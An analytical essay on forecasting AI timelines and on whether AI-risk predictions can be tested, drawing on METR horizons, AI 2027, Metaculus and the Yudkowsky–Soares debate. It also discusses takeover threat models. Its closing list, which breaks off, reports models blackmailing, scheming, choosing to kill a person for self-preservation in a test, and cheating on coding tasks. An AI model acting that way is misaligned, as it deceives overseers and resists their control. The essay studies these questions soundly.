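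The most serious objection was about a chart of progress in algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow. Newer algorithms beat older ones even on old computers. Researchers in past decades would have used them if they had thought of them, so they were held back by a lack of ideas as well as by hardware. Armstrong and Sotala made the same point in 2012 when they criticized forecasters who expect AI as soon as computers match some measurement of the brain. Such a calculation estimates when one obstacle will be gone, but doesn't show whether there are others.

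People who agree about the flaw disagree about whether it makes the forecast date too early or too late. Yudkowsky thought that new ideas would reduce the computing needed and so bring AI sooner than the calculation implied. One reader treated Cotra's date as the earliest possible one, because finding the ideas might take much longer than finding the money.

### Extrapolating a measured trend

Since 2025 the most influential trend has come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of one hour means the model completes about half of the tasks in the set that take a skilled person an hour. The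 hour is the person's working time, not the model's, and the result doesn't imply that the model can do half of all hour-long jobs.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months later. In the same table, the horizon doubles every 89 days when measured since 2024 and about every 196 days when measured since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates by several groups put the doubling time at about four months.

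Forecasts that extend the trend depend heavily on the doubling time used. The table below shows how long it would take to get from a horizon of 16 hours to tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) or a year (2,000).

| Doubling time | Wait for month-long tasks | Wait for year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

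The starting point is 16 hours because METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that the model fails. The strongest models now complete most of METR's tasks, so the estimate falls near or beyond the longest ones, where a few results can change it a lot. In May 2026, METR could only report "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. New long tasks are expensive to make because a skilled person has to spend days on each one.

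Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not show how long it must be before AI can replace programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo had assumed that this required a horizon of three years at an 80 percent success rate, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he lowered the requirement to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in the method, including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The three forecasters also began to use revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers.

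The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark has little to do with real work. OpenAI and Google have published AI's success rates on tasks inside their own companies. At Google, AI models reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take people about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusts for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, perhaps tenfold, because specialists finish tasks in their own field faster than the programmers it timed.

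If horizons on real work also double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. That would be a problem for forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027, but not for forecasts of 2035. Naam's more damaging claim is that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than those on METR's benchmark. From June to October 2026, the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the METR trend implied. But this covers only a few months at one company, and Naam's adjustment adds uncertainty. Employees may also give messier tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, a forecast about AI research at these companies should be tested on that research, and Naam's figures come closer to this than METR's benchmark does.

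### Writing a dated scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Its timing matched the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the writing began. By publication, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

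In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he and his co-authors faced a trade-off in writing the scenario, because a vague story is more likely to be true but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think about. If a scenario has ten independent details and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is only about 35 percent. Readers tend to find a story more convincing as it gains details, even though the added details make it less likely.

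Kokotajlo had made an earlier forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027*, credits him with getting almost everything right. The misses include a wave of AI propaganda that never came. He also expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. For these two events, he did a decent job of predicting what would happen but a poor job of predicting when, since his dates were more than a year too late.

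*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, measure by measure.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

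The team concluded that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32 (21/0.65), which moves the first date to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of the scenario from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The team then pushed both dates back, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. In July 2026 it raised its estimate of the pace to about 75 percent. Without the correction for slower growth, that would put the first date in August 2027 and the end of the scenario in December 2028.

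The forecasters graded themselves, so their grading choices matter. In the original grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the team kept the lower figure. On METR's time horizon, the result depends on which of the team's curves is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their originally published graph, which contained an error. They reported both numbers, though they could have used the error as a reason to report only the more favorable one. A critic who saw only the original graph would reasonably say that the forecast had missed.

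Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace too, though the team admits that some described what was already true. A larger limit is that the grading covers 2025, the ordinary part of the scenario. In the scenario, AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically in 2027, and nobody can test that prediction by checking revenue in 2025. The grading makes the scenario's authors more credible as observers of the industry, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that acceleration will happen.

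### Forecasts that have come due

*2025 in AI predictions* collects several short-term forecasts that failed. Elon Musk thought that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The paper rates this "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the hardest open questions in mathematics, in 2025, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, which was clear enough that everyone could agree he was wrong.

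Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of this at around 6 percent, after having to work out what would count as the prediction coming true. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

Other forecasts put the date too late. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports this forecast and a much older one. In 1903, about two months before the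 Wright brothers flew, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take from one million to ten million years.

The same page cites forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, to argue that fast progress keeps surprising experts. In 2021 the pooled date for the first truly general AI was 2049. It fell to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. The page leaves out the years after that, when the date barely changed. In July 2026 it was October 2032. Forecasters who moved their date 16 years closer in two years must have thought they had learned something, but the event hasn't happened, so nobody can yet say whether the later forecasts are more accurate than the earlier ones.

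Metaculus users have also moved a date later. Between August 2025 and July 2026, their date for "weakly general AI", which has a lower standard, went from April 2027 to August 2028. That is a shift of 16 months in 11 months, whereas a constant monthly chance of arrival would have shifted the date by only 11. AI models improved quickly during that time. The reason for the shift may be that the question requires a single system to pass a particular set of tests, including an old Atari game and a version of the Turing test. If no one runs those tests, the date can move later even as the technology advances.

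### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed many forecasts. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

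Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI had caused a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

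It was a large change to base on one report, and the report is hard to check. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and is only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that smaller acceleration as well, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Whether the forecasters were badly surprised or about right therefore depends on how the data are read.

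The causes of the acceleration are also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the trend depends on how long investors keep paying, the kind of condition Popper thought forecasters forget.

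Lifland and colleagues combined several methods in their November forecast. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also took their August model, discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's figure, and got a median of February 2027 from the rest. That median deserves less weight because fewer than one in 25 of the simulated futures matched. It therefore depends on outcomes that the model's builders had thought improbable, and they are still unsure why the model was wrong.

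The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing a similar speed-up, and adds that past failures of prediction are not what matters now. Those failures do still matter for new forecasts, because a group that was this surprised in November should widen its range of dates in both directions.

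In 2025 the *AI 2027* team moved its date back, as Internet of Bugs complained. But in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update brought the team's dates slightly closer, and the November update brought them closer still. Unlike Walter, the team gave its reasons each time. The current date may still be wrong, and since a single report can move the forecast this far, a later one could move it back.

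### Dates, definitions and conditions

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they are forecasting different events. Kokotajlo's automated coder, the superhuman AI researcher and Metaculus's general AI are different milestones, and a forecaster could expect them years apart without contradiction. In the AI Impacts survey, even questions about "every task" and "every occupation" produced very different dates.

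The widest gap between forecasts is far too large for differences in definition to explain. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median date was 2050, and superforecasters gave 2047. Lifland and colleagues use a standard at least as demanding, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. The institute ran its survey in April and May, before METR's report, but a few months of news cannot account for a gap of about two decades.

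Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still differ by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch gives Lifland and the founders of Mechanize as an example. Lifland sees rising scores as progress toward AI that can do the whole job, whereas Mechanize's founders think the scores leave out much of what makes jobs hard. Another year of rising scores would not bring their dates together, but Naam's data from inside the companies might, since it is about what they disagree on.

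The meaning of a forecast date also depends on the conditions attached to it. The institute's panel gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80 percent chance of being true, so the panel's answers together imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50 percent at some later date. A newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the condition and overstates the experts' confidence.

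Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The assumption is reasonable in a forecast of what the technology can do, but in late 2026 it is far from certain to hold. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown. If the companies go through with it and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, that won't show whether the forecast was right, because its assumption will not have held.

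## Whether an outcome can be foreseen when the path to it cannot

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish predicted dates for advanced AI and revise them in public. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date but are confident about the outcome, and they explain why in *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to their book. A *hard call* is a prediction that depends on details nobody can know, such as when an invention will arrive or who will make it. An *easy call* is a prediction about where a process ends up, which can be easy to make even when the details can't be predicted.

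*Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, quotes its first examples of outcomes that can be foreseen when the path cannot. Anyone can predict that you won't win the lottery tomorrow, though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted ten minutes later, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be.

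Quirk also searched the book for everything it calls an easy call. The list includes the predictions that artificial minds will exceed human ones, which is close to the arrival claim, and that a superintelligence will leave no human survivors, which is the harm claim. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that easy calls can fail. When the flight attendant Vesna Vulović's plane crashed in 1972, her death was an easy call, but she survived.

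The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. It points out that when Szilard wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, he had no way of knowing that the first one would be ready to test in six years, although that would have been very useful to know.

Szilard was right to warn of the atomic bomb without giving a date. But we remember him because the bomb worked, and it is harder to count the people who predicted inventions that never came. He also had more evidence in 1939 than he'd had a few years earlier. Big Think reports that in 1932 he read a novel by H. G. Wells about "atomic bombs", which burned for a very long time instead of exploding all at once. The next year he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed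 getting energy from atoms. Then chemists in Germany split uranium, and in early 1939 Szilard and others found that uranium gives off extra neutrons when it splits, which a chain reaction needs. If they had found none, he would have had much less reason to warn anyone. So he could look in advance for a result that the bomb depended on, even though he couldn't say what year it would arrive.

### Three ways to know the end without the path

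It is easy to predict that ice in hot water will melt and that a lottery ticket will lose, even without knowing which possibility will happen, because nearly all the possibilities lead to the same result. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner, 9,999,999 tickets lose. Similarly, almost all the possible arrangements of the molecules in a glass of hot water and melted ice are liquid.

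But counting possible outcomes only supports a prediction if we know something about how one of them gets chosen. We can safely predict that a lottery ticket will lose because the draw is random. If the person running the lottery had a reason to make that ticket win, the number of losing tickets would be much weaker evidence.

A radioactive atom is predictable for another reason. If its half-life is one minute, it has a 50 percent chance of decaying in any minute it survives to. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one half to the 60th power, which is less than one in a billion billion. The confidence that it will decay within the hour comes entirely from the measured half-life. If the atom were of an unknown kind, it might be stable, and nobody could say whether it would decay at all.

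In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he expects to see if he believes that Garry Kasparov plays chess better than an ordinary grandmaster. He can't predict either player's moves. He can only guess the best move, which gives him the same guess for both. But he does predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city doesn't know which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but knows that they will get there.

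To make these predictions, we need to know what someone wants and that he is good enough to get it. One reader of the essay compared them to predicting the temperature of a room whose thermostat is set to 20 degrees, which you can do without knowing when the heating will switch on. The reader added that we know Kasparov can beat ordinary masters because he has done it before. Chess ratings turn such records into numbers. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the points, and we can predict this without any theory of how the stronger player thinks.

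### Barnett's reply about endpoints

Yudkowsky has answered the charge of unfalsifiability by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the events leading to them. Barnett called this an evasion in the 2024 exchange about MIRI's strategy. Forecasters usually predict the near future better than the distant future, and he wanted to know why the reverse would be true of AI.

One participant answered that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single value. The average temperature of a decade is easier to predict than the temperature on one afternoon, but the climate of 2040 is no harder to predict than the climate of 2100. A forecast for 2100 also depends heavily on the path, because it needs an estimate of how much carbon people will emit before then.

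The participant then gave a better example, a projection that the Gulf Stream will collapse before 2095, most likely around the middle of the century. He took this to mean that the current has about a 60 percent chance of still flowing in 2040 and less than a 5 percent chance in 2100, though he admitted that this was a loose reading. His reasoning holds whether or not the projection is accurate. If an event is nearly certain to happen eventually and nobody can undo it, a forecaster is least sure whether it will have happened by dates near her median estimate, and much surer about the distant future. But this assumes that the event is nearly certain, which is disputed for dangerous AI.

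Barnett accepted that an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Chemists can often predict what a reaction will settle into without being able to observe the unstable stages in between, and they have strong theoretical and experimental grounds for these predictions. He had seen no such grounds for AI. Nobody had shown that AI development ends in one particular state however people go about it, and even if it does, showing that everyone is dead in that state would take further evidence.

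This account of who bears the burden of proof seems right to me. The examples of the ice, the atom and the chess engine show that it is possible to predict an outcome confidently without knowing the path to it, but each prediction rests on a law, a measurement or a record. Anyone who makes the same kind of prediction about AI has to say which of these supports it.

### Who is playing, and for what

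People usually compare AI to Stockfish, a chess program that can beat any human. You can be sure you will lose to it even though you can't predict its moves. Barnett thought the comparison leaves too much out.

- Why should building an advanced AI start a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses?
- Why are there two players, with all humans on one side and all AIs on the other?
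- Does the AI want to win, or want anything?
- Does winning mean getting more resources than humans have, or killing everyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question about wanting with the example of Stockfish, a chess program. According to Lawfare, they say it "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits mistakes. On their view, a mind trained to succeed will likewise come to act as if it wants to succeed, and companies are already trying to build AI that pursues goals by itself. This is a reasonable answer to whether AI will pursue goals at all. But Stockfish "wants" only to win at chess. It doesn't try to stop you from closing the program, and its skill is not evidence of what it would do in a contest over anything else.

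With Stockfish, we also know the goal because programmers put it there. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we lack this knowledge for the systems most likely to become very capable. We don't need to predict the next move of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, if we know the move will bring it closer to winning. But suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. It gets good at this, but when they release it into the world, it starts painting the ground red. It had learned to prefer red ground rather than to solve labyrinths, and its success in training would have looked the same either way.

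Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the argument against people who claim that an AI is safe because they know its goals. It applies equally to people who claim to know that an AI's goals will be fatal. If nobody knows a system's goals, the chess comparison alone can't show that humans will lose to it.

### What a theory should say about the interval

Another participant in the same exchange took a position between Barnett and his opponents. On this view, a true theory about an outcome should usually yield some predictions about the time before it, even if it can't answer every question about that time. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its color, but she can say where telescopes will find it next month. If it isn't there, her prediction of the impact is probably wrong too.

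An epidemic forecast that assumes a growth rate can be tested early. Suppose 100 people have a new disease and a forecaster assumes that cases will double every ten days. She would predict about 3.3 million cases after 150 days (15 doublings), and the same assumption gives 6,400 cases after 60 days (six doublings). If there are only 500 cases by day 60, she should revise her forecast for day 150 then.

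The participant had these two examples and the climate in mind. But the examples that favor Yudkowsky provide more information about the interval than they first seem to.

| Case | What nobody needs to predict | What the same knowledge predicts on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ice in hot water | Where each molecule goes | The ice shrinks and the water cools |
| Atom with a one-minute half-life | The moment it decays | A 97% chance that it has decayed within five minutes |
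| Game against a chess engine | Its next move | It won't give away its queen for nothing |
| Climate in 2100 | The weather on a given day | Average temperatures in 2040 and 2070 |
| Asteroid on a collision course | Its color | Its position next month |
| Epidemic | How hard a vaccine will be to make | The number of cases in two months |

Some predictions, however, cannot be tested against events that come before the outcome. Nothing that happens to a lottery ticket before the draw shows whether it will win. Leonardo da Vinci thought that people would be able to fly because birds can. He was right, though it took about four centuries and the successful machines did not flap their wings. But his idea implied nothing about what someone in 1700 should expect over the next fifty years. Someone who holds a theory like this needs another way to show that it is true.

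Yudkowsky has made at least one prediction about the period before the catastrophe he expects. In a debate with other researchers over how fast AI will transform the economy, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died. If growth instead ran at 30 percent for several years, with people still alive and in charge, that would be evidence against his account of how the catastrophe will happen. Ordinary growth would only weakly support his account, because people who expect no catastrophe also predict ordinary growth.

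AI systems are more useful than the economy for examining the harm claim. Yudkowsky and Soares say that current training methods produce goals that nobody intended, so their theory should have implications for today's models, although the two sides disagree about what evidence those models provide.

### How far the distinction supports the arrival claim

Yudkowsky argues that someone will eventually build general intelligence, because human brains prove it is physically possible and researchers keep trying to build it and making progress. He thinks we can't predict the date from a graph of computing power, because progress also depends on ideas, as critics of Cotra's calculation pointed out. The prediction of eventual success doesn't require knowing the date, but it does assume that people will keep working and can solve the remaining problems.

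That argument is closer to Leonardo's than to the case of the ice, because the brain is an existing example of intelligence, as the bird was of flight. Such an example shows that something is possible, but not that people can build it at a price they will pay. The sun shows that fusion releases energy, but physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without producing a commercial power plant. The brain also shows only that human intelligence is possible, and a dangerous system might need to be far more capable than any person. But it is unlikely that evolution stopped at the limit of what is possible, and a machine can run faster than a brain and in many copies.

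*Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, a review, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI's success in narrow fields as a sign of what it will do everywhere. Chess and protein structure prediction have clear goals and plenty of data, and the review argues that scientific discovery has neither. This objection concerns what AI can learn to do, so further progress or the lack of it can test it. It would be stronger against a claim about the next ten years than against one with no deadline, because having no deadline gives researchers longer to find other methods.

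Barnett wrote that he had no disagreement with Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky meant only that superintelligence is possible, that people will one day develop it and that they should be careful. The distinction between foreseeing an outcome and foreseeing its path supports the arrival claim fairly well, since a person can reasonably think it more likely than not that dangerous AI will arrive eventually without knowing when or how. But no measured half-life or count of possibilities supports the claim, so we can't be as certain of it as we are that ice will melt. The arrival of dangerous AI also depends on people continuing to try to build it, which Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning to prevent.

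### Why the harm claim needs more

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler breaks the book's argument into three claims. The first is that a superintelligence built with today's techniques will have goals its makers did not intend. The second is that it will achieve those goals best without thriving humans, who use resources it needs and might build a rival. The third is that it will be capable enough to kill everyone, whatever precautions people take.

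The distinction between outcome and path most helps the claim about capability. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns, who could not have predicted the weapons but had good reason to fear strangers with much better technology. Quirk notes that a superintelligence would have many possible routes to victory and would need only one to work, so finding one route implausible doesn't refute the claim. If ten independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 percent. But the routes may not be independent. If they all require the AI to get control of factories without anyone noticing, good security around factories could block all ten.

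The claims about goals are closer to predicting that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will win. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's exact preferences are practically impossible to predict, just as nobody watching our distant ancestors could have predicted ice cream, but that those preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. They treat the exact preferences as a hard call and use our ignorance of them to make an easy one, because there are vastly many possible goals and few are compatible with our survival.

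As with the lottery, this depends on how the goals get chosen. Barnett and colleagues argue that training is nothing like a blind draw, because it adjusts all the connections in an AI's network directly, whereas evolution could shape our brains only through our genes. They compare training to bringing up a child. A child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too, however many other opinions are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a child starts with a human brain and an AI does not. Either side could be right about how training works, and counting the possible goals can't show which one is.

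Since all three claims have to be true, their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each claim a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, gets 73 percent for all three together. Someone who gives 95 percent to capability but only 50 percent to each of the other two gets 24 percent. Quirk's view is nearer to the second. He agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed ours and that a superintelligence could defeat us, but he is less persuaded that it would choose to.

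The harm claim also differs from the prediction that ice will melt because it is conditional. Adler explains that Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill us, but think humanity could learn to build a safe one, given enough time and chances to learn from failure. He also says they don't claim to know how superintelligence will be built or whether it will take a new kind of AI. If the methods change a great deal first, the prediction may no longer apply. Even if today's methods would be fatal, to predict that the first superintelligence will be fatal they have to assume that developers won't find much better methods in time, which is a hard call by their own standards.

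## When rival theories expect the same observations

An optimist and a pessimist about AI can agree on almost everything that will happen before the first superintelligence. Both may expect AI to write most software and do original science, and disagree only about what it will do once nobody can stop it. In the 2024 exchange, Barnett called MIRI's theories unfalsifiable. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that the real difficulty was this overlap in predictions, and that it also applied to Barnett's own theory.

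Kokotajlo holds that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. When people call a theory unfalsifiable, they mean that it and some rival predict the same events, which makes the rival equally unfalsifiable. Suppose one theory says that superintelligence will kill everyone and another says that it won't, but both give a 70 percent chance that AI will do most office work by 2035. Whether or not that happens, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the result gives no one a reason to change their credence in the deadly theory, whether they started at 20 percent or 80. Kokotajlo thinks a critic who favors the optimistic theory should admit to preferring it on other grounds and expecting to go on preferring it, because nothing will happen in time to test either one. The critic shouldn't argue that the deadly theory is false because it is unfalsifiable.

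In another exchange, Kokotajlo compared the dispute to one about a dog in a burning room. Someone who predicts that the dog will burn to death also predicts that the room will get hotter and brighter. Checking whether the room heats up can test this view against the view that the fire will go out, but not against the view that the fire will grow and the dog will somehow survive. Kokotajlo says people who warned about AI made many testable predictions that conflicted with the views of the doubters of their day, who thought that AGI was impossible in our lifetimes or that AI would be a tool and not an agent. As the evidence came in, he says, the doubters accepted that AGI was coming but still believed it wouldn't kill anyone, and they began to call the opposite view unfalsifiable.

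This is partly fair, but the predictions that came true support the arrival claim rather than the harm claim. Kokotajlo's opponent in that exchange pointed out that they weren't specific to MIRI, and that one might as well defer to Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for his optimism about AI. The opponent also compared the warning to a prophecy of supernatural doom, which we would want backed by a few miracles before we sold our possessions. Kokotajlo agreed that the crux was which comparison fits better. But we know what fire does to dogs because we have seen it, and nobody has seen what a superintelligence does to people, so choosing the fire comparison assumes a good part of the harm claim.

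Martin Randall, another participant, objected that ordinary falsifiability isn't symmetric. If Jesus comes again tomorrow, that refutes "Jesus will not come again", but a day without his return refutes neither that claim nor its opposite. This is Popper's point about white ravens. Kokotajlo answered that someone who believes Jesus will return must give tomorrow some probability, however small, so an uneventful day counts slightly against the belief, and enough of them would refute it for all practical purposes. He added that by the strict definition even the leading theories of cosmology are unfalsifiable, because they all allow a tiny chance that you are a *Boltzmann brain*, a mind with false memories that random particles have formed by accident and that could observe anything. Randall replied that cosmologists assume they aren't Boltzmann brains, and that their theories can then be contradicted.

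Barnett and Kokotajlo mean different things by "unfalsifiable." Randall suggested calling theories that predict the same events "indistinguishable," which would have avoided the confusion. Barnett was using "unfalsifiable" in its usual sense, so it is unfair to accuse him of misusing it. But Kokotajlo's question is better for deciding what to believe, because evidence changes the odds between theories only when they predict different things. His answer doesn't help MIRI much. If no observation yet distinguishes between the theories, a pessimist whose estimate is above 80 percent reached it by theoretical argument alone, and Barnett's complaint was that those arguments are weak.

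### Judging a theory and judging a person

Kokotajlo does think the charge of unfalsifiability is useful when applied to people. Fortune-tellers and pundits often avoid predicting anything their listeners don't already expect. A good forecaster looks for disagreements with others and offers to bet on them. So when we decide whose judgment to trust, we should compare how much each candidate seeks out tests. By that standard, he thought MIRI did better than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI. He also thought that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

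In reply to Kokotajlo, Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo describes his views as similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. This suggests that Barnett's complaint was more about whether people had made detailed predictions from their theory than about the theory itself.

Randall tried to measure that conduct by listing the predictions in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which included that an AI can earn money, be charismatic, cure cancer and prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thought that the predictions, which few people accepted at the time, had aged very well, but that nothing could have contradicted them. If the Claude of 2025 had had no charisma, it would still have been true that an AI *can* be charismatic. We can give MIRI credit for holding an unpopular view that turned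 out to be right, but less credit for taking a risk, since it gave no date by which the predictions had to come true.

### What a rise in confidence requires

A participant who posts as TurnTrout used the law of expected evidence against MIRI, whose staff seem to have become more confident of catastrophe over the years. If events made them more confident, the opposite events would have made them less confident, so their theory was testable all along. TurnTrout found that people sympathetic to MIRI usually deny this. But if the theory predicts nothing before the catastrophe, no event so far can have supported it. If it does predict something, MIRI's staff should be able to name what would have counted against it.

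One participant in the exchange did say what had persuaded them. They said people kept giving invalid reasons for their beliefs about when AI will arrive and about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They also said that other researchers' hopeful plans turned out to have visible flaws, which mostly didn't guide what those researchers tried next. The participant predicted from this, among other things, that there will still be no clear theory of alignment.

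This meets TurnTrout's demand, because a clear and widely accepted theory of alignment would have had to make that participant more hopeful. But the lack of such a theory is weak evidence against Barnett, because he doesn't expect one either. He doubts that anyone can solve these problems in advance with a mathematical theory, and he and his co-founders expect developers to make AI safe by testing it and fixing what goes wrong. The lack of a theory is mainly evidence against someone who thought alignment researchers would have solved the problem by now.

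Others replied that people can change their minds without observing anything. A mathematician, for example, may come to know a theorem just by thinking. When someone reposted the 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that the case for AI risk has to be partly logical, because some dangerous behavior won't appear until systems are very capable. If a person can work out how a model might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry that a future model could do the same, even if no current one can.

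Reasoning is a way to learn, but a version of the law applies to it too. Before the mathematician checks a proof, she should think it might contain an error, and finding one would lower her confidence in the theorem. Someone who has spent 20 years thinking about AI and found only arguments for catastrophe should ask whether they looked as hard for arguments against it. They should also expect less agreement from others than a mathematician gets, because nobody can check an argument about superintelligence line by line like a proof.

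### Six incidents and millions of friendly conversations

Yudkowsky and Soares do name observations that they count in their favor. The online appendix to their book lists six:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
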